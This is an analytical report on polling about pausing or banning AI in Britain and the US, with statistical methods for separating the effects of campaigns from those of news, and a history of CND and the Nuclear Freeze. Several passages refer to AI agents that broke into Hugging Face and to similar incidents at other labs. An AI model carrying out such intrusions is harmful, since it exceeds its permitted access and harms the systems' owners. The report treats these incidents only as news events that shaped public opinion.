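In December 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for Diffusion, which studies how to talk to voters about AI. Diffusion carried out the work with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Its *UK AI Compass* reports that 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly, but describes the country as not "asking anyone to stop". People who think AI is developing too fast may want better rules or more time to adapt, so the 65% shouldn't be counted as support for a ban.

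| Date | Pollster | Question | For | Against | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov | Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | ControlAI |
| 18–19 October 2023 | YouGov | International treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% | Not given | ControlAI |
| By May 2024 | Public First | Slow the development of advanced AI | 40% | 35% for the same pace, 10% for faster | Dupont and colleagues |
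| By May 2024 | Public First | Ban new research into AI now | 17% | 40% | Dupont and colleagues |
| 16–17 January 2025 | YouGov | Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60% | Not given | ControlAI |
| December 2025 | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 65% | 2% said too slowly | Diffusion |

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

ControlAI's polls in 2023 and 2025 got similar results, which may mean that support held steady for 15 months or that different questions happened to get similar answers. In 2023, 60% supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, and in 2025, 60% would have prohibited it. In 2023, 74% wanted to prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman, and in 2025, 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence. The questions may not be comparable because a treaty would bind other countries as well as Britain, unlike a national law, and ControlAI's summaries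 do not show that YouGov used the same wording in both polls.

No British pollster seems to have repeated a question about pausing, slowing or banning AI in identical words since 2023. The questions that pollsters have repeated are about other attitudes.

YouGov has the longest series. When asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, according to YouGov (2023). By mid-2023, 17% did, still far below the 55% who chose nuclear war and the 38% who chose climate change. The share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from AI rose more, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023.

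Answers to other questions barely changed later that year. In May 2023, 17% said their first thought about AI was its threat to human survival, compared with 18% in the week of Britain's AI safety summit that November. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that attitudes had stayed constant on every question in the survey. In November, 35% were pessimistic about AI's impact and 16% were optimistic.

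In December 2025, YouGov reported that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This figure and the 17% from 2023 don't show that alarm more than quadrupled, because respondents in 2023 had to choose AI over other dangers, while those in 2025 only had to say whether it concerned them. Public First found a similar gap within a single year. When it showed people a list of technologies, 43% picked human-level AI as likely within 30 years, but 72% called it likely when asked directly, according to Dupont (2023), in *AI Safety*.

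Only one of these series runs from 2023 to 2026, and it comes from Britain's official statistics office. ONS (2026) asks people whether they agree that AI will benefit them. The share who agreed barely changed, from 38% in November 2023 to 36% in June 2026, but the neutral share fell from 47% to 37% and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to a record. If everyone gave one of these three answers, about 27% disagreed in June 2026, nearly twice the 2023 share. Many people have evidently stopped being neutral, and on balance they have become negative. However, the question is about personal benefit, and a person who finds AI useful at work could still want a pause.

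| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (2022) | 17% (2023) |
| YouGov: government should plan for threats from AI | 27% (2016), 44% (2022) | 64% (2023) |
| YouGov: first thought about AI is the threat to survival | 17% (May 2023) | 18% (November 2023) |
| ONS: AI will benefit me | 38% agree, 14% disagree (November 2023) | 36% agree, about 27% disagree (June 2026) |

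Public First also asked in both 2023 and 2024 whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. In 2024, 54% said it was, which Dupont and colleagues describe as a rise of over a third in a year, so the 2023 figure must have been about 40%. Like Quinnipiac University's similar question in the US, this measures surprise rather than what people want done.

The foreword to the same report, by an analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, presents a finding about technology in general as optimism about AI. Public First found that 53% were optimistic about the impact of technology on the economy and society. When YouGov asked specifically about AI a few months earlier, only 16% were optimistic.

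### Official and academic surveys

The government's tracker, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, has larger samples than most commercial polls. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government body, set it up and kept its methods consistent across the first three waves, according to its report *The tide is changing* (2023). The polling company Savanta interviewed 4,320 adults online in summer 2022 and 4,225 in August 2023 (CDEI, 2023). UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reports that 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral.

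The neutral share was only 35% in YouGov's poll that November. Question format probably explains most of the gap, since opinion is unlikely to have shifted so far in under three months, especially as YouGov's results had been steady since May.

More than 5,000 people took part in the tracker's fourth wave. Concerns dominated their view of AI, though they were split on whether its overall effect would be good or bad, according to *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024). The tracker is useful for following the public's general mood, but a change in that mood would not show how many people had come to support a pause.

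The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, have surveyed the public twice. In November 2022 they asked over 4,000 adults what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 62% chose laws and regulations, according to their report *How do people feel about AI* (2023). In November 2024, 72% supported laws on the use of AI, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*. The share who wanted to be able to appeal to a human against an AI decision rose from 59% to 65%.

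If the institutes asked the question the same way both times, support for regulation grew by ten points in two years. That would help ControlAI, whose statement for lawmakers asks for binding regulation. It would be much weaker evidence of support for the pause that PauseAI wants, because most of the laws people have in mind could still allow AI development at full speed.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement would be a good question for pollsters to repeat because its wording is fixed. When Public First asked people in 2023 whether they agreed with it, 48% agreed and 12% disagreed, according to Dupont. Another pollster could ask it again with the same answer options to find out whether more people now accept the campaigns' main argument.

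### Britain and the United States

Perrigo wrote that ControlAI's results mirrored those of recent American surveys, but the polls used different questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed polling on AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI* and found that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. A fair comparison needs to hold all three constant.

In December 2025, 65% of Britons thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 64% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll published the following October. But the summer's incidents came between the two polls, so Americans might have been less worried than Britons in December and become equally worried by October.

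Public First gave Americans and Britons similar choices about the pace of AI development. In 2023, 33% of Americans wanted to slow it down, compared with 40% of Britons in 2024. The seven-point gap could reflect a difference between the countries or a change in opinion over the year. Dupont and colleagues polled Americans as well as Britons in 2024, so Public First may already have the figures to determine which.

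The British government has paid for a survey better suited to comparing countries. Before the 2023 summit, the polling company Deltapoll asked the public in nine countries about AI safety, and CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports widespread support for safety testing. But companies can test their models without slowing down, so even a precise comparison of support for testing would not show which country is keener on a pause. There seems to be no matched British and American result on pausing, slowing or banning AI.

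### Whether AI is a priority

In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, 66% of voters agreed that AI was an important issue for public policy. That August and September, Public First had given people a list of issues and asked them to choose three that politicians should do more about. Only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, compared with 50% for NHS waiting lists, 44% for energy bills and 28% for immigration. As in the American polls, people tended to rate AI as important when asked about it alone but rarely chose it over other issues.

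Dupont argues that asking people to choose three issues sets too high a bar, because other abstract concerns, such as speeding up scientific progress, scored about as low. He is right that people can want action on an issue that isn't among their top three. But a government also has to choose which issues to act on first, so the 4% may predict its behaviour better than the 66%.

In June 2026, the ONS found that the issues people named most often were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). AI was not in the top three, even though people could name several issues.

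That survey ended on 28 June, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two surveys for King's College London also came shortly before the disclosure. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reports the first wave of a new tracker, for which the polling company Opinium interviewed 2,000 people in April. They were more negative than positive about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of the 2,055 adults Deltapoll surveyed in June deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of worries about privacy and security.

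All three surveys can serve as baselines for measuring how opinion changed after the summer's incidents and Sobel's September bill, if the pollsters repeat their questions unchanged. ControlAI could also repeat the question about smarter-than-human AI from its January 2025 poll, which YouGov carried out when only a handful of lawmakers had signed the group's statement. The results would show whether public opinion had changed as support in Parliament grew.

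## Telling campaign effects from news events

Even if the ONS and King's College London repeat their early-summer questions, the answers won't show how much of any change came from campaigns, because the alarming news and the campaigning peaked in the same weeks. Alarming news and campaigning also largely coincided in the spring of 2023.

### Two crowded periods

ChatGPT was still spreading when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March. On 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine for shutting down AI development. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May, eleven weeks after GPT-4's release.

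The summer of 2026 had even more news events. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents with their own models, according to Mondaq. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for aligning Anthropic's models with their users' interests, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Miotti writes that the lawmakers' letter to the prime minister came three days after Coxon's warning, which puts the warning on 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill.

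| Date | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Release of GPT-4 | A company |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | A campaign |
| 29 March 2023 | Yudkowsky's article | An individual |
| Early May 2023 | Hinton's resignation | An individual |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | A campaign |
| 21 July 2026 | Disclosure of the agents' attack | A company |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Company staff, with two non-profits |
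| By September 2026 | Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta | Companies |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon's warning | An individual |
| 8 September 2026 | Bill to prohibit superintelligence | An MP, with ControlAI's draft |
| 11 September 2026 | Letter to the prime minister | Lawmakers, with ControlAI as publisher |
| 12 September 2026 | Call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI progress | A company head |

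Some of these events also helped cause others. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and some signers of the staff letter had the hack in mind. Miotti writes that after Coxon's warning, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI "seized the moment" to call for a slower pace.

When a campaign draws on a news event, the event's effect is hard even to define. Suppose a volunteer tells a neighbour about the attack on Hugging Face, and the neighbour, who had never heard of it, signs a petition. Her signature depended on both the attack and the conversation, so adding the effect of the news to the effect of the campaign would count it twice.

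### Search data and news counts

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 texts and after Britain's AI safety summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, conclude that warnings about extinction are a poor way to do it.

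Search data can miss a campaign's effects. Services such as Google Trends set the busiest point on a chart to 100 and show everything else relative to it, so searches for a phrase can rise tenfold for a week and still look flat beside those for a much bigger story. People alarmed by the pause letter may also have searched for Elon Musk or GPT-4 instead. Still, the data make it unlikely that the 2023 texts left large numbers of people reading about extinction for months.

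*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles with language about warnings, risk or other kinds of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. The number of such articles may have risen much more. If, hypothetically, the total number of AI articles tripled, the number that mentioned danger would have grown to about 3.6 times its earlier level. But only about 48% of the passages that described a risky situation named AI as part of it, so some of the danger in these articles came from something else.

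Most of the new coverage was probably not about extinction. In Sweden, articles on short-term risks, such as unreliable facial recognition in policing, increased most after ChatGPT's release, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). Articles on long-term risks increased less, and most articles made no central argument about risk. These studies compare coverage before and after ChatGPT, so they can't show whether GPT-4 or the pause letter brought more coverage in March 2023.

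Evaluators also have to count mentions of AI risk separately from mentions of a campaign. Mondaq's article on the events of summer 2026 covers the bill to prohibit superintelligence as one of its main subjects, but doesn't name ControlAI, which drafted the bill. A search for ControlAI's name would miss the article, while a search for "AI safety" would find it along with many reports on the Hugging Face attack that had nothing to do with any campaign.

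Counting mentions of a campaign can also overstate how many people took part. *Go mobilize*, a post comparing AI protests with earlier ones against genetically modified crops, notes that both got far more coverage than their small number of protesters would suggest. A useful count would therefore separate articles that name a campaign, articles that discuss its proposal without naming it, and articles that mention only the risk.

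Nobody seems to have published such a count, or any search data, for July to September 2026. The best evidence of what people noticed comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages on AI risk. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session, although the later sessions took place on 13 and 20 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Focus groups are small and don't represent the country, but these sessions are a reason not to assume that a story widely discussed in AI had reached the public.

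### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, according to Gallup. Protests, letters and paid videos all increased over the same period, but so did incidents and worries about work. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Fear for their own careers would explain these answers at least as well as a campaign about extinction.

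Gallup's article doesn't give the interview dates, so readers can't tell from it whether people answered before or after the July attack.

The extinction statement is an even harder case, because nobody could poll the public on its exact wording before it was written. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about it on 2 and 3 June 2023, within four days of publication, and 59% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 voters agreed in a July YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. The 11-point difference doesn't establish that the statement increased agreement, because the two polls had different pollsters and populations, and even a real gain could have come from the news.

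### What size of change a poll can detect

Before asking what caused a change, a researcher has to know that there was one. For two separate polls, the 95% margin of error on the change is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n1 + p(1 − p)/n2)

If two polls each survey 1,000 people and support is near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the change between them is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be chance.

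The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The poll took place a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it could serve as a baseline. The margin of error on a change from 86% is about three points, smaller than for an evenly split question, because answers vary less when a large majority agrees. But support can rise by at most 14 points, so a question that divided people more evenly would leave more room for a rise.

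The margin also makes polls look more sensitive than they are. If support really rose by 4.4 points, two polls of 1,000 would find a statistically significant change only about half the time, since random errors make the measured change too small as often as too large. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change. The number of people needed in each poll is then:

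n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

In this formula, d is the true change, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. If a campaign reaches 1% of adults and persuades a tenth of them, national support rises by 0.1 percentage points. Then d is 0.001, and each poll needs about 3.9 million people.

| True change in support | People needed per poll | Share of adults to reach, if a tenth change their minds |
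|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 100% |
| 6.3 points | About 1,000 | 63% |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 20% |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 10% |
| 0.1 points | 3.92 million | 1% |

An ordinary national poll will therefore miss nearly any effect a campaign of this size could have. A flat result isn't evidence that the campaign failed, and a five-point rise is almost certainly too large for the campaign to have caused alone. A bigger sample wouldn't separate the causes, because even two polls of 3.9 million people would measure only the combined effect of the campaign and the news, though very precisely.

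Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect because it removes much of the chance variation between samples. Social Change Lab did this with 1,415 people before and after a week of motorway blockades by the British climate group Just Stop Oil. With two separate polls of that size, the measured change would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. If, for illustration, people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, interviewing the same people would reduce that margin to about 1.6 points. Other news from the same week would still affect the results of either method.

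A campaign can measure its effect much better by choosing at random who receives its message, then surveying only those people and a comparison group. If a tenth of the recipients change their minds, the groups will differ by ten points, and 392 people in each group are enough to detect this. If only half open the message, the difference falls to five points and each group needs 1,568 people. A campaign that already pays for videos with over a million views can afford this.

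### Methods for separating a campaign from the news

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before an event to predict what would have happened next. The simplest version fits this equation:

Y(t) = a + bt + cD(t) + e(t)

Y is the outcome, such as weekly sign-ups, and t is time. D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, so c is the jump relative to the existing trend. Random variation is represented by e. The method assumes that the trend would have continued without the event and that nothing else changed at the same moment.

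PauseAI's sign-ups jumped from about 100 a week to 681 when Coxon resigned, which is far too big a rise for an ordinary trend to explain. But PauseAI's own protests, the British bill and Coxon's warning all fell close together, so c would measure the combined effect of that week's events. Later counts would at least show whether sign-ups stayed high or fell straight back.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that heard the same news but not the campaign:

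effect = (change where the campaign was active) − (change where it was not)

Suppose a campaign sends leaflets to every home in Bristol but none in Leeds. Support for a pause rises from 50% to 58% in Bristol and from 51% to 57% in Leeds. The estimated effect of the leaflets is two points, and the other six are attributed to whatever raised support in Leeds. The method assumes that support would have changed equally in the two cities without the leaflets. This would be wrong if the campaign had picked Bristol because people there were already becoming worried. People in Leeds might also see the campaign's videos, which would make the leaflets look less effective. With four polls of 1,000 people each, the estimate's margin of error is about 6.2 points, so a two-point effect could not be distinguished from no effect.

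When an event happens during a survey, researchers can compare the people who answered before it with those who answered after. This assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which they may not be, because keen respondents often answer early. The method also depends on lucky timing. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on the 22nd. Two more days of interviews might have shown how people responded to the launch, though with about 530 people in each half, the margin of error would have been six points. A survey under way on 8 September 2026 could not have separated the effect of Coxon's warning from that of Sobel's bill.

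Chance can also affect how many people protest. Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places. Where the weather was good, more people came, the local movement later became stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. The basic calculation is:

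effect per marcher = (outcome in dry places − outcome in rainy places) / (turnout in dry places − turnout in rainy places)

If places that stayed dry on the day of the rally had on average 300 more protesters and 600 more Republican votes than places where it rained, each extra protester would account for two votes. These numbers are invented, but Madestam and colleagues did find that an extra protester brought in well over one vote. They had to assume that, among places with similar usual weather, rain that day fell by chance, and that it affected later votes only by changing the size of the rally.

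AI protests are too few and too small for researchers to estimate their effects using rainfall. Irreplaceable's walkout covered 50 American cities and campuses, a promising number, but only about two dozen people came in San Francisco. If rain halved a crowd of that size, a researcher would have to detect the political effect of about 12 people staying home.

Randomised message tests are the most direct way to separate a message's effect from that of news. A computer randomly assigns people to see the message or not, and both groups live through the same events, so on average only the message differs. The groups may stop being comparable if many people who dislike the message drop out halfway. Most of the evidence on warnings about AI comes from this method, though several well-known tests lack a control group.

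### Experiments on messages about AI risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar.

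| Effect of reading about existential risk | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

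Five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and nobody else moving. This effect was significant after correcting for the large number of tests, but it was not when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question on a ten-point scale.

The researchers mainly asked whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding doesn't cover institutions, which could still move funding or regulators' attention from one kind of harm to another.

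For campaigns, the gap between belief and action matters more, because someone can move a quarter of a step towards believing in a catastrophe without acting on it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article gives results only for beliefs about AI's harms.

Arguments seem to have small effects too. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, reports that AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people, and those who read arguments for AI risk raised their estimate of the danger by 1.3% on average. When people also read counter-arguments, more of them lowered their estimate than raised it. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also significantly influenced their answers, so the 1.3% figure is unreliable.

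Studies without a control group find much larger effects. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and some may have overstated the effect out of politeness.

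Kestin and Soares asked audience members the same questions before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin raised objections in the discussion that followed. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

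Because the event lasted about an hour, other news is very unlikely to explain the change in estimates. Social pressure is a more likely explanation, since people had just heard the speaker argue for a high number, though the survey was anonymous. People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before the talk. Nobody seems to have surveyed them again a month later.

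Rethink Priorities tried to check whether people hide their real views by also asking them to guess how others would answer. In its April 2023 poll, 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population would say so. Some people may have understated their own fears, or they may have overestimated other people's. The poll also asked about a pause, but the wordings used for comparison came from separate YouGov surveys, so this was not a randomised test of wording.

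Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings people find most compelling. In each of 15 questions, their 1,063 respondents saw four of 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the 18 messages against one another but doesn't measure how much any of them persuades people, so even the top-ranked message may have no effect. A campaign for an AI pause also can't simply switch to the top-ranked theme, because a voter worried about jobs may want retraining or unemployment pay instead of a pause.

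No one seems to have run an experiment on AI protests themselves, perhaps because the protests are so new. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* dates the turn towards mass campaigning to roughly the past two years, and quotes a Social Change Lab report that described most AI safety advocacy as "insider-focused". A cheap first test would be to show one random group a news report with a paragraph about a protest, and another the same report without it.

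### From the survey to the street

Effects in these experiments may not appear outside them, because the researchers make sure that people see the message. Participants agree to read five headlines and answer questions immediately afterwards, but at home they could scroll past all five. Even if Hoes and Gilardi's effect of 0.28 of a step lasted, a campaign that reached 1% of adults would raise the national average by 0.0028 of a step.

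People who choose to read a campaign's message are also unrepresentative of the public. Subscribers to ControlAI's emails are probably worried already, so the message can change their views less, while the people it would surprise most are the least likely to open it. In public debate, opponents also respond, and AI Impacts' result suggests that counter-arguments can cancel a small gain. The effect may also fade within days.

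But field effects can also be larger than survey effects. A survey participant reads a warning once and may never mention it to anyone, while a real campaign can repeat it for months and friends can pass it on. The Tea Party protests brought in more than one vote per extra protester, and an experiment on isolated individuals could miss much of an effect like that. A campaign's effect may therefore be larger or smaller than a survey suggests.

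### Do events or campaigners change minds?

PauseAI UK expects AI progress to be the main driver of its growth. It aims to turn existing public concern into action through protests, training and local groups, and doesn't see persuading more of the public as its strength. On this view, OpenAI's agents worried people more than any leaflet could, and a campaign should be ready to receive those people.

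Some evidence suggests that news events can raise public interest in AI safety independently of campaigns. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after events it had not caused. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after reports of suicides, although two years of letters about extinction had hardly changed them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on the day Sobel introduced his bill, linked the British and American bills to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

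Events can also weaken objections that arguments can't. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4% of those explaining their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought AI might become a threat later but wasn't one yet, and a real attack by AI agents gives them a reason to reconsider.

The other account is that the same events can support different conclusions, and that campaigns influence which ones people draw. Miotti took Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face attack as grounds for an international ban on superintelligence. In response to the same summer's events, Amodei called for slower progress and Mondaq's article argued for global regulation. Voters who each hear only one of these responses may reach very different conclusions about what should happen next.

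ControlAI had also prepared for such a moment, since it had finished drafting Sobel's bill before Coxon's warning. Without that work, worried MPs would have had no drafted ban to support on 11 September. In the United States, Miotti writes, ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation to ban superintelligence. He doesn't claim that they used ControlAI's draft. Comparing the texts would show whether they did.

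Engagious' focus groups come closest to showing how news and interpretation combine. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the script described the Hugging Face attack instead, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The attack added something that the warnings had lacked, but most participants had not heard of it, so it had not influenced them until somebody explained it.

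As is usual in a before-and-after study, several changes between the two rounds could have contributed to the difference in results. Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, and two more weeks of news had passed. The first round found that people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the more persuasive story may have raised alarm without adding much support for the rules.

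A campaign's interpretation of an event can also backfire. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which found that politicising AI reduces the potential to mobilise people around it. A campaign that ties an alarming event to one party might therefore do worse than one that presents the event without interpretation.

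PauseAI UK acts on both explanations. If an AI disaster happens, the group plans to have volunteers contact every major British newspaper so that reports mention a global pause agreement. That would be an attempt to shape how people understand the event, whatever the group thinks drives its growth.

An experiment could measure how much each part matters by dividing people at random into four groups. One would read nothing relevant, one a plain report of the attack, one a campaign's argument for a ban, and one the report followed by the argument. Suppose support for a ban came out like this:

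| | No argument | Campaign's argument |
|---|---|---|
| No report of the attack | 50% | 52% |
| Report of the attack | 54% | 63% |

In this invented result, the argument adds two points by itself and nine points after the report. The extra seven points come from the interaction between the argument and the report, so neither PauseAI UK's account nor the rival one explains them alone. Detecting a seven-point interaction with 80% power would take about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

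## Growth of the anti-nuclear movements, 1958 to 1984

PauseAI and most other AI campaigns are only about three years old, so nobody knows how large they will become. Two campaigns against nuclear weapons have much longer histories. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in 1958, and the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign started in the United States in 1980. Both drew very large crowds within about three years but later shrank, and historians still disagree about what they achieved.

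### CND's two rises

A group of writers, clergy and politicians set up the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in November 1957, while Britain was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. About 5,000 people came to its first public meeting in London on 17 February 1958. That Easter, a small pacifist group organised a 52-mile march, with CND's support, from London to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. According to a student poster by Plonka, the first marches drew up to 10,000 people and later ones drew 50,000 to 150,000. The usual figures are 60,000 for 1959 and 150,000 for both 1961 and 1962, so turnout had stopped growing before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

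Six months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to nuclear war, a Gallup poll found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957, perhaps because President Kennedy seemed to have handled the crisis well. In August 1963 the nuclear powers agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test, which was one of CND's demands, and support for CND declined. CND held only a one-day march in 1964, partly because the previous year's march had exhausted the organisers. Turnout can therefore fall because people are less afraid, because governments have granted a demand, or because the organisers are tired.

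CND had no national membership until 1967, so membership figures can't be used to compare its first rise with its second. Its membership ranged from 1,500 to about 3,200 between 1967 and 1978. In December 1979, NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, including cruise missiles in Britain. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the same month. By April 1980, over 40% of people in a British poll thought nuclear war was likely within ten years, according to Kate Hudson, CND's vice-president.

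| Year | National members | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4,267 | NATO's missile decision and the invasion of Afghanistan, both in December |
| 1980 | 9,000 | Ronald Reagan's election as US president |
| 1981 | 20,000 | American arms build-up |
| 1982 | 50,000 | Labour adopts unilateral disarmament |
| 1983 | 75,000 | The Conservatives win an election; the missiles arrive |
| 1984 | 90,000 | – |
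| 1985 | 110,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |

Membership more than doubled every year from 1979 to 1982, then grew by half in 1983 and by a fifth in 1984. If the earlier growth rate had continued after 1982, membership would have reached about 258,000 in 1984, nearly three times the real number. A forecast that assumes PauseAI UK will keep doubling every seven months could be too high for the same reason.

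Organising doesn't explain all of this growth. Hudson credits CND only with embracing a "spontaneous upsurge of groups and activities", which is believable because a CND leader has good reason to claim more credit for the organisation. The Independent also ties the revival to Margaret Thatcher's decisions to buy Trident and accept the American missiles.

The Independent puts CND's peak membership at 110,000, in 1985. This figure is fairly reliable because Lewis (1997), who had campaigned against CND, accepts it. In a letter to the Daily Telegraph disputing a claim of 460,000, he argued that CND sometimes inflated its total by adding members of affiliated local groups. Hudson puts local membership at 250,000, and some of those people must also have been national members.

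Estimates of the crowd in Hyde Park on 22 October 1983 differ even more. Hudson gives 400,000, while the LSE, which holds CND's archives, gives about 300,000. Lewis writes that an aerial survey found fewer than 100,000. He was not neutral, but a survey is a better method than guessing, and Bruce Kent, CND's general secretary, called its claim of 250,000 for an earlier rally "a modest guess".

CND gained these members without persuading many more people to support its main demand, unilateral nuclear disarmament. Support stayed at around one in four for decades, and it fell from 31% to 21% between September 1982 and January 1983, while membership was rising fast. CND was evidently recruiting more of the people who already agreed with it. More of the public agreed with CND on narrower questions, and Hudson reports clear majorities against cruise missiles and Trident.

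### The American Freeze

In April 1980, the young defence researcher Randall Forsberg and three peace organisations published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how activists took this proposal to town meetings, councils and state legislatures before turning to national politics.

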